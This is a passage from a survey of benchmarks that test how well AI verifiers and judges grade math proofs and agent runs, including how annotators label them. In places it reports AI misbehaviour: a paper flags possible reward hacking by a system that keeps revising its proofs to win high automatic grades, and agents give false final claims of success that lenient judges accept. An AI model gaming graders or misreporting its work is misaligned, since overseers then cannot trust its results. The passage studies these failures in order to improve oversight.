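Gan and colleagues report that their model outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when each guided a search through partial solutions. The two models also differ in their underlying language model and training data, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from allowing repairs.

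### PRM800K and the first-error rule

The first-error rule became common through PRM800K, a dataset Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. Their annotators labelled each step 1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative). Researchers who need only two classes have to decide how to classify the neutral steps. Zheng and colleagues counted them as correct when they trained a reward model on the data.

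Lightman and colleagues collected the labels in two phases. In the second, annotators stopped at the first wrong step, which saved work and avoided the question of how to label the steps after it. But the flawed solutions in that phase's test set also end at the first wrong step, so a scorer could always find the error by naming the last step. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted only the 90 complete solutions in the first phase's test set, all written by one model, as usable for testing whether a model can find errors.

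PRM800K is therefore mainly a training set. Gan and colleagues point out another limitation. Annotation stopped at the first error, so the later reasoning has no labels from which a model could learn what a successful repair looks like. They use the step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and add solutions that have only an outcome label, from which a model can learn about repairs indirectly.

### ProcessBench and the limits of outcome labels

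ProcessBench applies the first-error rule to 3,400 complete solutions. The first error typically comes early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and steps 1 to 5 for the two Olympiad-level sources.

Many solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step. The table gives the numbers for each source. Its last column shows how accurate a program would be if it called a solution sound whenever the final answer was correct.

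| Source | Solutions with a correct final answer | Of these, solutions with a wrong step | Accuracy of a final-answer check on all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 98% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 74% |

In ProcessBench, a program that checks only final answers can pass a solution with a wrong step but never fails a sound one, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the few solutions that had a wrong answer but no wrong step. An outcome label of "incorrect" is therefore reliable evidence of a flaw, but "correct" is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning. If a developer trained one of these models on final answers alone, using problems like those in Omni-MATH, about half of the rewarded solutions would contain flawed reasoning.

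Zheng and colleagues found that the share of flawed solutions rose with difficulty for every model that wrote them, and no model was much worse than the others. The 51.8% needs some caution because it includes missing justifications as well as false statements, and we can't separate the two because the annotators didn't record the kind of error.

Omni-MATH also contains questions for which a correct final answer is weaker evidence of a correct solution. When the task is to prove a given statement, even a bad proof can end with the right line. Pandit and colleagues count 10.3% of ProcessBench as open-ended, all of it from Omni-MATH, or about 350 of that source's 1,000 solutions. The rise from GSM8K to OlympiadBench doesn't depend on these questions, so the general trend holds, but the rates for current models could be quite different.

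The same finding bears on how developers train process reward models. Many of the PRMs available in 2024 had learned from automatic labels, which rated a step by how often a model that continued from it reached the right answer. If a model can reach the right answer through a faulty step, such a label can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues' own PRM, trained on the human labels of PRM800K, averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 42.1 for the best of the others. (The score, balanced F1, combines the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions and is low if either is low.)

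General language models prompted to find errors, called critic models, did better still. GPT-4o averaged 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and o1-mini 87.9. The last two write out long reasoning first, so they can work through each step before judging it. Because o1-mini already scored so high in 2024, ProcessBench has since had little room to separate the strongest critics.

The benchmark is still useful for testing small models and new methods. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity so that it judges more or less strictly. With this adjustment, Qwen3-8B scored 72.3 overall, slightly above the larger Qwen3-14B at 71.6. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates reasoning into a formal language that a program can check. In a small test on the GSM8K part, it wrongly accepted 9.7% of solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4%. This corresponds to a balanced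 F1 of about 89, below the 93.2 that o1-mini reached on GSM8K problems two years earlier.

### Hard2Verify: three tasks from one set of labels

The 200 responses in Hard2Verify contain 1,860 steps, of which annotators labelled 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect. The published accuracy figures imply that 42 of the 200 responses had no errors. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors.

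Because the annotators labelled every step, the researchers could set three tasks:

- In the step-level task, the verifier judges each step as correct or incorrect.
- In the response-level task, the response counts as correct only if every step is correct. The verifier's verdict follows from its step judgements in the same way.
- In the error-identification task, the verifier names the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench.

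The response-level task is the least strict. If the only independent error is in step 3 and the verifier flags step 7 instead, it still correctly rejects the response but fails the error-identification task. The table shows results from 2025. Its first two columns give the percentage of correct steps that each verifier accepted and the percentage of incorrect steps that it rejected. The other columns give balanced F1.

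| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Step level | Response level | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
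| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

All six verifiers accepted most of the correct steps, so they differed mainly in how many wrong steps they caught. GPT-4.1 accepted about 86% of the wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues point out that the verifiers' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a verifier may need some of that ability to notice what is missing from a proof.

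Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' benchmark. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of their benchmark's responses to set the score below which a step counts as wrong. The published percentages are consistent with a test on the other 100, of which 18 were free of errors. The model recognised 10 of these 18 as error-free and located the first error in 23 of the 82 flawed responses. If it had recognised two more or two fewer of the 18, its score would have been about 39 or 34. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the small sample can't explain such a large fall from the ProcessBench score.

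Scores also depended on how the researchers asked for the first error. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every step and then took the first one it rejected, its score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, and GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Judging every step may make a model read each one more closely. But Seed-OSS-36B's score fell from 45.2 to 33.6 with the same change. Differences between verifiers' scores on this task therefore partly reflect how well the prompt suits each model.

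### Spending more computation on verification

Pandit and colleagues tried giving verifiers more computation, both by letting them reason for longer and by collecting several verdicts. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20b's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 also improved, by about 12% of its low-effort score.

Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20b brought almost no improvement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so one careful reading works better than several hurried ones. Voting also helps only if the errors vary between readings. If a hurried verifier misses the same gap nine times out of ten, most of the verdicts will miss it too.

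### Checking one's own work

Three of the verifiers had also written the proofs, so Pandit and colleagues could test how models judge their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other two models' proofs. This may be because Gemini's errors were harder to find, rather than because it has a blind spot for its own mistakes, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch.

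The researchers also compared how often each model wrote a step correctly with how often it judged a step correctly when checking the same solutions. The models were nearly always more accurate at judging, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving and that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks.

This standard is easier to meet than it seems. If a model writes a 10-step proof and 6 steps are correct, its solving score is 60%. A verifier that accepts every step without reading it would also score 60%, because it would be right about those 6. The model therefore beats its own solving score if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. Rejecting one of the four wrong steps and no correct ones would be enough, but such a verifier would be of little use for training.

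### Hard2Verify scores in 2026

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) repeats the step-level test with GPT-5.4 and the original prompt, and reports a balanced F1 of 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With a different prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, so changing the prompt made a larger difference than changing the model. The newer model may be no better at this task, or both models may be close to the highest score the labels allow. Two experts can disagree about whether a step has enough justification, and a verifier would lose points whether it applied the stricter or the more lenient standard. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to reread the steps on which GPT-5.4 and the annotators disagree.

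Small models are still far behind on these proofs. With the adjustment from *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Qwen3-8B scored 33.4 on Hard2Verify with long reasoning, less than half its ProcessBench score without long reasoning.

Other researchers count errors instead of steps. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) measures the share of wrong steps that a verifier finds on Hard2Verify, but on ArxivMathGradingBench it measures the share of separate errors found. It also measures how often a verifier finds every error in a proof. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, one early mistake can make many later steps count as wrong, and a verifier that catches the mistake and follows its consequences gets credit for every wrong step. Counting errors gives credit for each mistake only once, and the result depends less on how the proof is divided into steps.

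### Grading whole proofs

Mathematics competitions usually score a proof as a whole, which allows partial credit without labelling every step. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. The grader being tested receives only the problem and the proof, and must choose one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The set has roughly equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

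The best accuracy in 2025 was 54.0%, by OpenAI's o3. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO scored 50.2%, so being able to write excellent proofs didn't make it an excellent grader. Its average error was slightly smaller than o3's, however. Luong and colleagues converted the four categories back to 7, 6, 1 and 0 points and found that Deep Think was off by an average of 18.4% of the maximum, or about 1.3 points.

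The categories themselves add some error. Proofs with 3 and 4 points are almost equally good but belong to different categories. If a grader correctly places a 4-point proof in "almost correct", the conversion gives it 6 points, an error of 2 points. Even a grader that chose every category correctly would be off by 3.9% on average.

These results are hard to compare with the stronger ones of ProofAutoGrader, another system in the same paper, whose grades correlated with human grades at 0.93 on the same difficult problems. ProofAutoGrader, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, also receives a reference solution and grading guidelines. The correlation also compares the average grades of 14 models over 30 problems. If the grader gives one proof 2 points too many and another 2 too few, the average is still right, so it can rank models well while misjudging many individual proofs. Luong and colleagues found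 that it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on correct but unusual proofs, and they recommend it only as an aid to human graders.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) uses this grader to test a proof-writing system. Human experts also graded one full run for each of two underlying models, and their grades were highly consistent with the automatic ones. The paper recommends treating any large difference between human and automatic grades as a possible sign of reward hacking, because a system that repeatedly revises its proofs could produce ones that get high grades from an automatic grader but not from a mathematician.

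In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on individual proofs. They inserted errors into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave 48 proofs. Each error should lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. Mistakes in fundamental steps lose more points because they usually lead to deductions under other criteria too. The marking scheme thus accounts for the consequences of a mistake through the points assigned to each part of the argument, rather than through a right-or-wrong label on each later step.

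Two experts graded the proofs. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large differences count more than small ones. No model reached 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Some models were much too generous, such as Kimi-K2.5, which gave about 2 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict.

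The extra material didn't help every model. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed with the experts more closely without it, because they often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. On the short-answer benchmarks, nearly every judge did better with a reference. A possible reason for the difference is that using one proof to grade another requires understanding both, while comparing two final answers takes little mathematics.

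Ospanov and colleagues improved some models' grading by having them argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost nothing over a majority vote and stayed near 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used on a new theorem, which has neither. The study's 48 proofs of six problems are too few to rank the models precisely. All of the proofs contain deliberate errors, so the results don't show how well the models would grade mistakes that models make on their own.

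## Labelling the actions of tool-using agents

A wrong line in a proof does no damage outside the proof, and a later line can correct it. An agent acts on the world, so if it emails the wrong person or deletes a file, better reasoning in the next step won't undo the harm. The items in agent benchmarks are therefore *runs*, complete records of an agent's messages, its actions and what came back from the software, from the user's request to the end. (Many papers call a run a trajectory.)

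Agents also have to explore. A mathematics problem normally states everything the solver needs, but an agent may not know which files exist or which website has a fact until it looks. A search that finds nothing therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. A run can also fail for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a site being down or a product being sold out.

A judge often has no reference run, and one would be of limited use because many routes can lead to the same result. Developers usually write a script that checks the final state instead. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, point out that a script can't list every acceptable result of a request to draw a picture, and that a stored answer to "Who is the company's CEO?" becomes wrong when the company changes CEO. They ran a model judge on about 1,000 computer-use runs and found 71 on which it disagreed with the script.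 People who rechecked those runs without seeing either verdict agreed with the judge more often than with the script. Lù and Kazemnejad (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, found that the scripts of common web benchmarks tend to under-report success.

### Correct, neutral or wrong

AgentProcessBench, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, treats each message from the agent as one step, including any tool call in it. Annotators labelled all 8,509 steps of its 1,000 runs with one of three values:

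- **+1**: the step is correct and clearly advances the task.
- **0**: the step is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1**: the step is wrong or harmful. Examples include misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a stated policy and repeating a failed action without changing anything.

After a step gets −1, later steps that depend on the mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to a part of the task that the mistake doesn't affect.

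In an invented run, an agent works for an online shop that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer wants a refund for a laptop and a new delivery address for a second order.

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the laptop order, but the server times out | 0 | A reasonable attempt that failed for an outside reason |
| 2 | Searches by the customer's email address and finds a delivery date 45 days ago | +1 | A new approach finds the date it needs |
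| 3 | Tells the customer that the laptop arrived 15 days ago and qualifies for a refund | −1 | It misread the date |
| 4 | Issues the refund | −1 | The refund depends on step 3 |
| 5 | Changes the address on the second order | +1 | This task doesn't depend on the mistake |
| 6 | Admits the mistake and asks a manager to reverse the refund | +1 | It acknowledges the error and acts to correct it |

Step 4 would look fine on its own, because the agent called the right tool with the right order number. A first-error label, as in ProcessBench, would record only step 3 and omit the recovery. The three labels include the recovery, but they don't measure the damage. If the manager can't reverse the refund, the shop has lost the money even though half the steps are labelled +1.

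The right label would be less clear if the agent had simply repeated the first look-up in step 2. Under the guidelines, the label would usually be −1, although trying again after a time-out is often sensible.

Whether a run succeeds is a poor guide to how its individual steps should be labelled. In failed runs on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, 64% of the steps are correct, and in successful runs on HotpotQA, 14% are wrong.

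### Whether an error should carry forward

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to errors that carry forward. Its verifier scores a run against a list of criteria, and a mistake on one criterion shouldn't lower the score on the next. In one task, an agent had to list the members of the bands NSYNC and Backstreet Boys, find the one with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, which is one letter shorter than Kirkpatrick. The verifier took points off for the wrong choice but not for reporting Timberlake's net worth. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, reporting his net worth would also get −1, because that step depends on the wrong choice.

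The trade-off is the same as for mathematical solutions. Rosset and colleagues' scoring shows which skill failed, in this case counting letters rather than looking up the figure. Marking the later steps that depend on the error as wrong too avoids rewarding them.

Fan and colleagues tested their rule by having judges choose among eight runs for each task from GAIA, the set of harder research questions. The judges first kept the runs they considered successful, then chose among those using the step labels. When each step was judged independently, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's success rate fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. The published percentages fit a test of 53 tasks, so these changes amount to seven, three and two tasks. Only the seven-task drop is large enough to be much evidence for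 the rule, and it comes from a single judge.

### How well judges label steps

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges in early 2026. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview did best with reasoning turned on, matching 81.6% of the step labels. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first step with an error or recognised that there was none. The best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on these two measures.

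The published shares imply that roughly 63% of steps are labelled +1 (correct), so a judge that gave every step +1 would have a step score of about 63%. Eight of the 20 models scored 60% or less, which is below this baseline.

Fan and colleagues found that both judges, Gemini and the Qwen model, gave +1 too often, Qwen more so. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, many of which they labelled +1. They also had trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones. For example, a second search with slightly different words could be sensible exploration (0), pointless repetition (−1) or part of a necessary exhaustive search (+1). In training, a judge that labels exploration as wrong would teach an agent to guess instead of searching, and one that labels mistakes as correct would reinforce them.

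Part of the difficulty is that two careful readers could label the same step differently, depending on how much weight they give to what happened next. The prompt requires judges to assess each step only by what the agent knew at the time, but Fan and colleagues also observe that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, when the agent uses or ignores the evidence it found.

Judges also did worse on the longest quarter of runs from each source. Their scores for locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, and their step scores fell by 4 to 13.

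Weak agents can have a high share of +1 labels because they give up early. The position of the first error is therefore a fairer way to compare agents, although an agent that stops immediately still has little opportunity to make an error.

### Single actions on a computer screen

AgentProcessBench covers only agents that work through text. Other agents look at screenshots and operate a computer by clicking and typing. For *CUARewardBench* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team collected 272 runs by these agents on desktop software and labelled 346 of their actions.

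The team defined a correct action by its effect on the chance of success. Write p(before) for the probability that the run will succeed before the action and p(after) for the probability once the action has taken effect:

- correct: p(after) > p(before)
- incorrect: p(after) < p(before)
- redundant: p(after) = p(before)

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task. Finding the right menu might raise this to 70%, while overwriting the only copy of a file might lower it to 5%. Nobody measured these probabilities, so the annotators had to judge the direction of the change. That direction can also depend on which agent continues the run, because a capable agent may recover from an action after which a weaker one would fail.

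This definition allows hindsight, which Fan and colleagues' prompt rules out. If an agent opens a folder at random and finds the right file, its chance of success rises, so the action counts as correct. A judge who considered only what the agent knew beforehand might call the action neutral.

The team largely left out redundant actions, the closest equivalent to Fan and colleagues' neutral steps, because they were hard for annotators to identify and did less harm. It concentrated on good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. The final set has 182 good and 164 bad actions, including good actions in failed runs and bad ones in successful runs. A score on this set describes how a judge handles actions that are important and easy to misjudge, rather than typical ones.

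In October 2026, Shang, Liu and colleagues reported the highest accuracy on it so far, 81.3%, in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*. GPT-5 had scored 77.7% with one standard prompt and 74.9% with another. Although these scores are similar, GPT-5 was much stricter with the second prompt. It recognised 86.0% of the bad actions, up from 61.6% with the first prompt, but only 64.8% of the good ones, down from 92.3%. A developer could therefore get a lenient or a strict judge from the same model by changing the prompt.

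Shang and colleagues' method divides a run into groups of consecutive actions with a common subgoal and judges each action in light of the later actions in its group. The underlying model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only 67.3% and 70.8% with the two standard prompts. Accuracy was 73.7% when the researchers replaced the groups with fixed windows of five screenshots, and 75.7% when they put the whole run into one group. These comparisons support the idea that a judge needs to see an action's consequences without having to search the whole run for them.

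### Labelling every action

For CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues had people label each action as correct or incorrect in runs of 278 tasks across 177 applications. Only about 500 of the 5,634 actions are incorrect. To find hard cases, the researchers ran their own judge on a larger pool and kept tasks where it had little confidence in either success or failure. Like VerifyBench-Hard, the benchmark therefore over-represents cases that are hard for a particular system.

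Accuracy would be nearly useless here, because a judge that never reported an error would be right about 91% of the time. Wan and colleagues instead report precision (the share of reported errors that are real), recall (the share of real errors that the judge reports) and F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
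| Shang and colleagues' method with Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 |

If there were 500 errors, the first judge, at its reported percentages, would find about 215, miss 285 and wrongly flag about 226 correct actions. Its overall accuracy would be about 91%, no better than never reporting an error. The judge from Shang and colleagues found more of the errors, but more than two-thirds of the actions it flagged were correct. They describe its F1 as the highest, but their comparison leaves out the first judge in the table, which uses larger models.

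Wan and colleagues publish no human score for single actions, so it's unclear how far these low scores are from the best possible result. On whole runs, a human expert's F1 against the benchmark's labels was 82.2. If people often disagree about which click was the mistake, some of the errors attributed to the judges will come from the labels.

### OSReward and false success

Labelling whole runs avoids having to assign blame to single actions. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, some of them 100 steps long. People wrote and checked the instructions, and agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families carried them out. An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by network faults, frozen programs or websites that block automated visitors, so any failures in the remaining runs should be the agents' own.

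Annotators read each run in full and labelled it a success or a failure. For questions, they counted even a correct answer as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or verified it through the computer. For example, an agent that gives a hotel's address from its training data fails unless it checks the address. This rule makes sense for testing whether an agent did the work, though a user who only wanted the address might not care how the agent found it.

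About 43% of the runs are successes. The next table shows results for five of the 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested, all models available by July 2026.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8 | 95.7 | 81.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 |

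Across all 27, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. In about two-thirds of all mistakes, the judge accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished. Judges of whole runs thus lean towards positive verdicts, as Fan and colleagues found for judges of steps.

Sun and colleagues traced the problem partly to the agent's account of its work. By default, a judge received the last five screenshots along with the agent's written thoughts and actions from every step. Removing this text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing the number or choice of screenshots changed only 5 to 7% of verdicts, about as many as running the same judge twice with some randomness. A judge that relies on the text can easily accept a false final statement such as "The file has been saved."

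The annotators had every screenshot, while the judges saw less. But showing the judges up to 16 screenshots produced no steady improvement, so missing images can't be the main explanation.

OSReward-Hard contains 284 of the runs, mostly ones that annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of them are failures. The best judge, again Claude Opus 4.8, scored 69.7%, about what a judge would get by rejecting every run. It was still more useful than such a judge because it accepted 69.8% of the successes while rejecting 69.7% of the failures. Qwen3-VL-30B rejected 1.5% of the failures.

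Training can reduce this leniency even in a small judge. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on nearly 100,000 judgements on which strong judges had agreed, then used reinforcement learning to reduce false successes. On the full set, the share of failures the model caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, but the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%.

A success label doesn't measure how well the agent worked, so annotators also rated the 440 successful runs for wasted steps and for how closely the actions followed the user's intention. The best judge scored 63.5% on these ratings, averaged over the two qualities with each rating level weighted equally. A judge can therefore be fairly good at recognising a finished task but poor at telling which of two finished runs was better.

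### Good work and a good result

Rosset and colleagues label the agent's conduct and the result separately. The process label records how well the agent carried out each part of the task, given what it could control. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because of a login page, and reports this clearly, the process is labelled a success and the outcome a failure. Sun and colleagues try to remove such runs, while Fan and colleagues would normally label the blocked attempt 0.

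An unrequested action can also make an otherwise good result count as a failure. One user asked an agent to compare delivery options for a car part at two shops, and the agent added the part to the cart. Rosset and colleagues count this as an outcome failure but lower the process score only partly. The Youtu-Agent Team also counts a side effect as a failure if someone would have to undo it, but ignores harmless extra clicks.

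Process labels seem harder to agree on. The next table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The Universal Verifier is Rosset and colleagues' own system.

| Comparison | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside annotators, before seeing the verifier's verdict | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier and the researchers' in-house annotators | 0.64 | 0.59 |
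| Universal Verifier and outside annotators, before they saw its verdict | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier and outside annotators, after they saw its verdict | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that process is more subjective than outcome, and the figures for the two human annotators support this. The evidence from verifiers is less consistent. The Universal Verifier agreed with people less on process than on outcome for the in-house labels, which the researchers had used to develop it, and for the labels that outside annotators gave after reading its reasoning. For the labels those annotators gave before reading its reasoning, it agreed more on process. Two older verifiers also agreed with the outside annotators slightly more on process than on outcome, but they produce only one verdict per run, which the researchers compared with both labels.

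In the same figures, the Universal Verifier's agreement with people's independent outcome labels was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. The claim that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds, on outcomes, only for the labels people gave after seeing its verdict.

Outcome labels can be doubtful too, as a re-check of AgentRewardBench suggests. For that benchmark, Lù and Kazemnejad had experts review 1,302 web runs by agents built on four models and record success, side effects and needless repetition. Among the runs that ended before the step limit, the experts labelled 312 as successful. Rosset and colleagues selected the runs they considered to be of the highest quality from these 312, and one of their annotators reviewed 30 of them, drawn at random. The annotator disputed 8 of the 30 success labels.

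One reviewer rejected 27% of the 30 runs that had been labelled as successes. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but a false positive rate is the share of real failures labelled as successes, which can't be calculated from a sample of only labelled successes. With 30 runs, the rejection rate for the pool they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many successes were wrongly labelled as failures.

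Some of the disputes may also come from a stricter reading of the task. In the published example, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose a mattress listing whose picture was a phone screenshot. The original annotator may have missed the difference or considered any screenshot close enough.

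## How human annotators are chosen, instructed and reconciled

An expert rejected 8 of 30 success labels in AgentRewardBench when reviewing runs that other experts had judged. Benchmark builders try to settle such disagreements before they publish. They test and train their annotators, decide what help to give them, collect more than one opinion, and resolve disagreements or discard the disputed items.

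### One solution on its way to a label

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial before they began labelling. For the problem cos n° = cos 568°, three annotators received the problem, a solution in numbered steps and a reference solution, and each had to name the first wrong step. The solution has the label 2 because its step 2 uses a false identity.

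Suppose two of them answered 2, while the third missed the false identity and objected only to step 3, where the angle 28° appears. A fourth annotator would then read the solution. If the fourth also answered 2, three people would agree and the label would be final. If the fourth answered 3, the vote would be tied and a fifth annotator would decide. If the fifth chose some other step, no answer would have three votes and the researchers would discard the solution.

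Other teams would have handled the same disagreement differently.

| Benchmark | Annotators | What they had to help them | First labels per item | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues | People with an hour's training | Reference answer, provisional answer type | At least two | A "meta-annotator" ruled on disagreements |
| VerifyBench, Li and colleagues | Experts in the four subjects | Reference answer | Two | A reviewer checked every item, and two annotators re-checked a sample of 800 |
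| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | Doctoral-level mathematicians | Reference solution and answer | Three | Up to two more people labelled the item, until three agreed |
| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | Mathematicians, most with advanced graduate education | Official solution | An initial annotation | Three rounds of review |
| AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues | Computer science graduates with a year's experience of language models | Official solution, labels from three models | Two | The experts discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus |
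| OSReward, Sun and colleagues | Six graduate students in computer science | A tool that replays the run step by step | Three | Two senior reviewers ruled on any split |

### Training, pilots and hours

Comparing a final answer with a reference takes less expertise than checking a proof. Yan and colleagues trained their annotators in a 60-minute video session and gave them written instructions, which stayed available on the labelling page. For each question, the annotators checked the provisional answer type and then judged four responses. They could skip the responses if the question was unsuitable, for example because it asked for a proof.

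For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues worked with Turing, a company that employs mathematical experts. The researchers labelled three responses, went through examples with the annotators, and revised the instructions over several rounds. The annotators then worked in batches, and the researchers spot-checked the labels as they arrived. Such a pilot is worth the delay because a vague rule can affect every item. If the instructions don't specify which step to mark when a proof omits a case, even excellent mathematicians who agree about the fault can mark different steps.

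Li and colleagues kept refining their guidelines during labelling. When annotators met an ambiguous or disputed case, they took it to the team responsible for the standards, discussed it until they agreed, and recorded representative cases for later use. This catches problems that a pilot misses, but items labelled early may follow an older version of a rule unless someone rechecks them.

Annotators who judge agents also need to know the software the agents use. Before labelling agent runs for OSReward, the six students divided up the platforms and used the applications. Someone who didn't know that a program saves its files automatically might fail an agent for never clicking "Save". Sun and colleagues also required a written reason for every verdict, to discourage snap judgements and give the senior reviewers something to examine.

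Six people is a small team for 1,128 runs with three labels each. If they shared the work equally, each labelled about half of the runs, so one lenient student could have influenced hundreds of initial verdicts. Requiring all three labels to match limits that influence, because any disagreement sends the run to the senior reviewers.

Careful labelling takes a lot of time. Hard2Verify took over 500 hours to label and review 200 responses, which is at least two and a half hours per response, or about 16 minutes per step. OSReward took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run across all readings. The time required helps explain why benchmarks with expert labels rarely have more than a few thousand items.

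### How many people, and who decides

Two annotators and a tie-breaker can be as reliable as a majority vote among three annotators, with fewer labels. Suppose annotators mark each response as correct or incorrect, each is wrong on 5% of responses, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two annotators will disagree on 9.5% of responses and make the same mistake on 0.25%. If a third person with the same error rate settles the disagreements, they will mislabel another 0.475%, for a total of about 0.7%. A majority vote has the same error rate but takes three labels per response. The tie-breaker procedure, which Yan and colleagues used, would take about 2.1.

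Annotators' mistakes are most likely to be related on the hardest items. If a response is so misleading that 40% of annotators misjudge it, a majority of three will be wrong 35% of the time. Adding annotators helps remove careless slips but does much less to correct confusions that many people share. At least two people labelled each of the VerifyBench questions on the hyperbola and the second derivative, yet both labels appear to be wrong.

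The number of possible answers also affects how informative agreement is. If annotators can only say "correct" or "incorrect", at least three of any five will agree, so a rule like ProcessBench's would never discard anything. ProcessBench annotators can name any step, so five of them may not produce three matching answers. Three matching answers are also stronger evidence than three matching yes-or-no verdicts, because people who are guessing are less likely to pick the same step.

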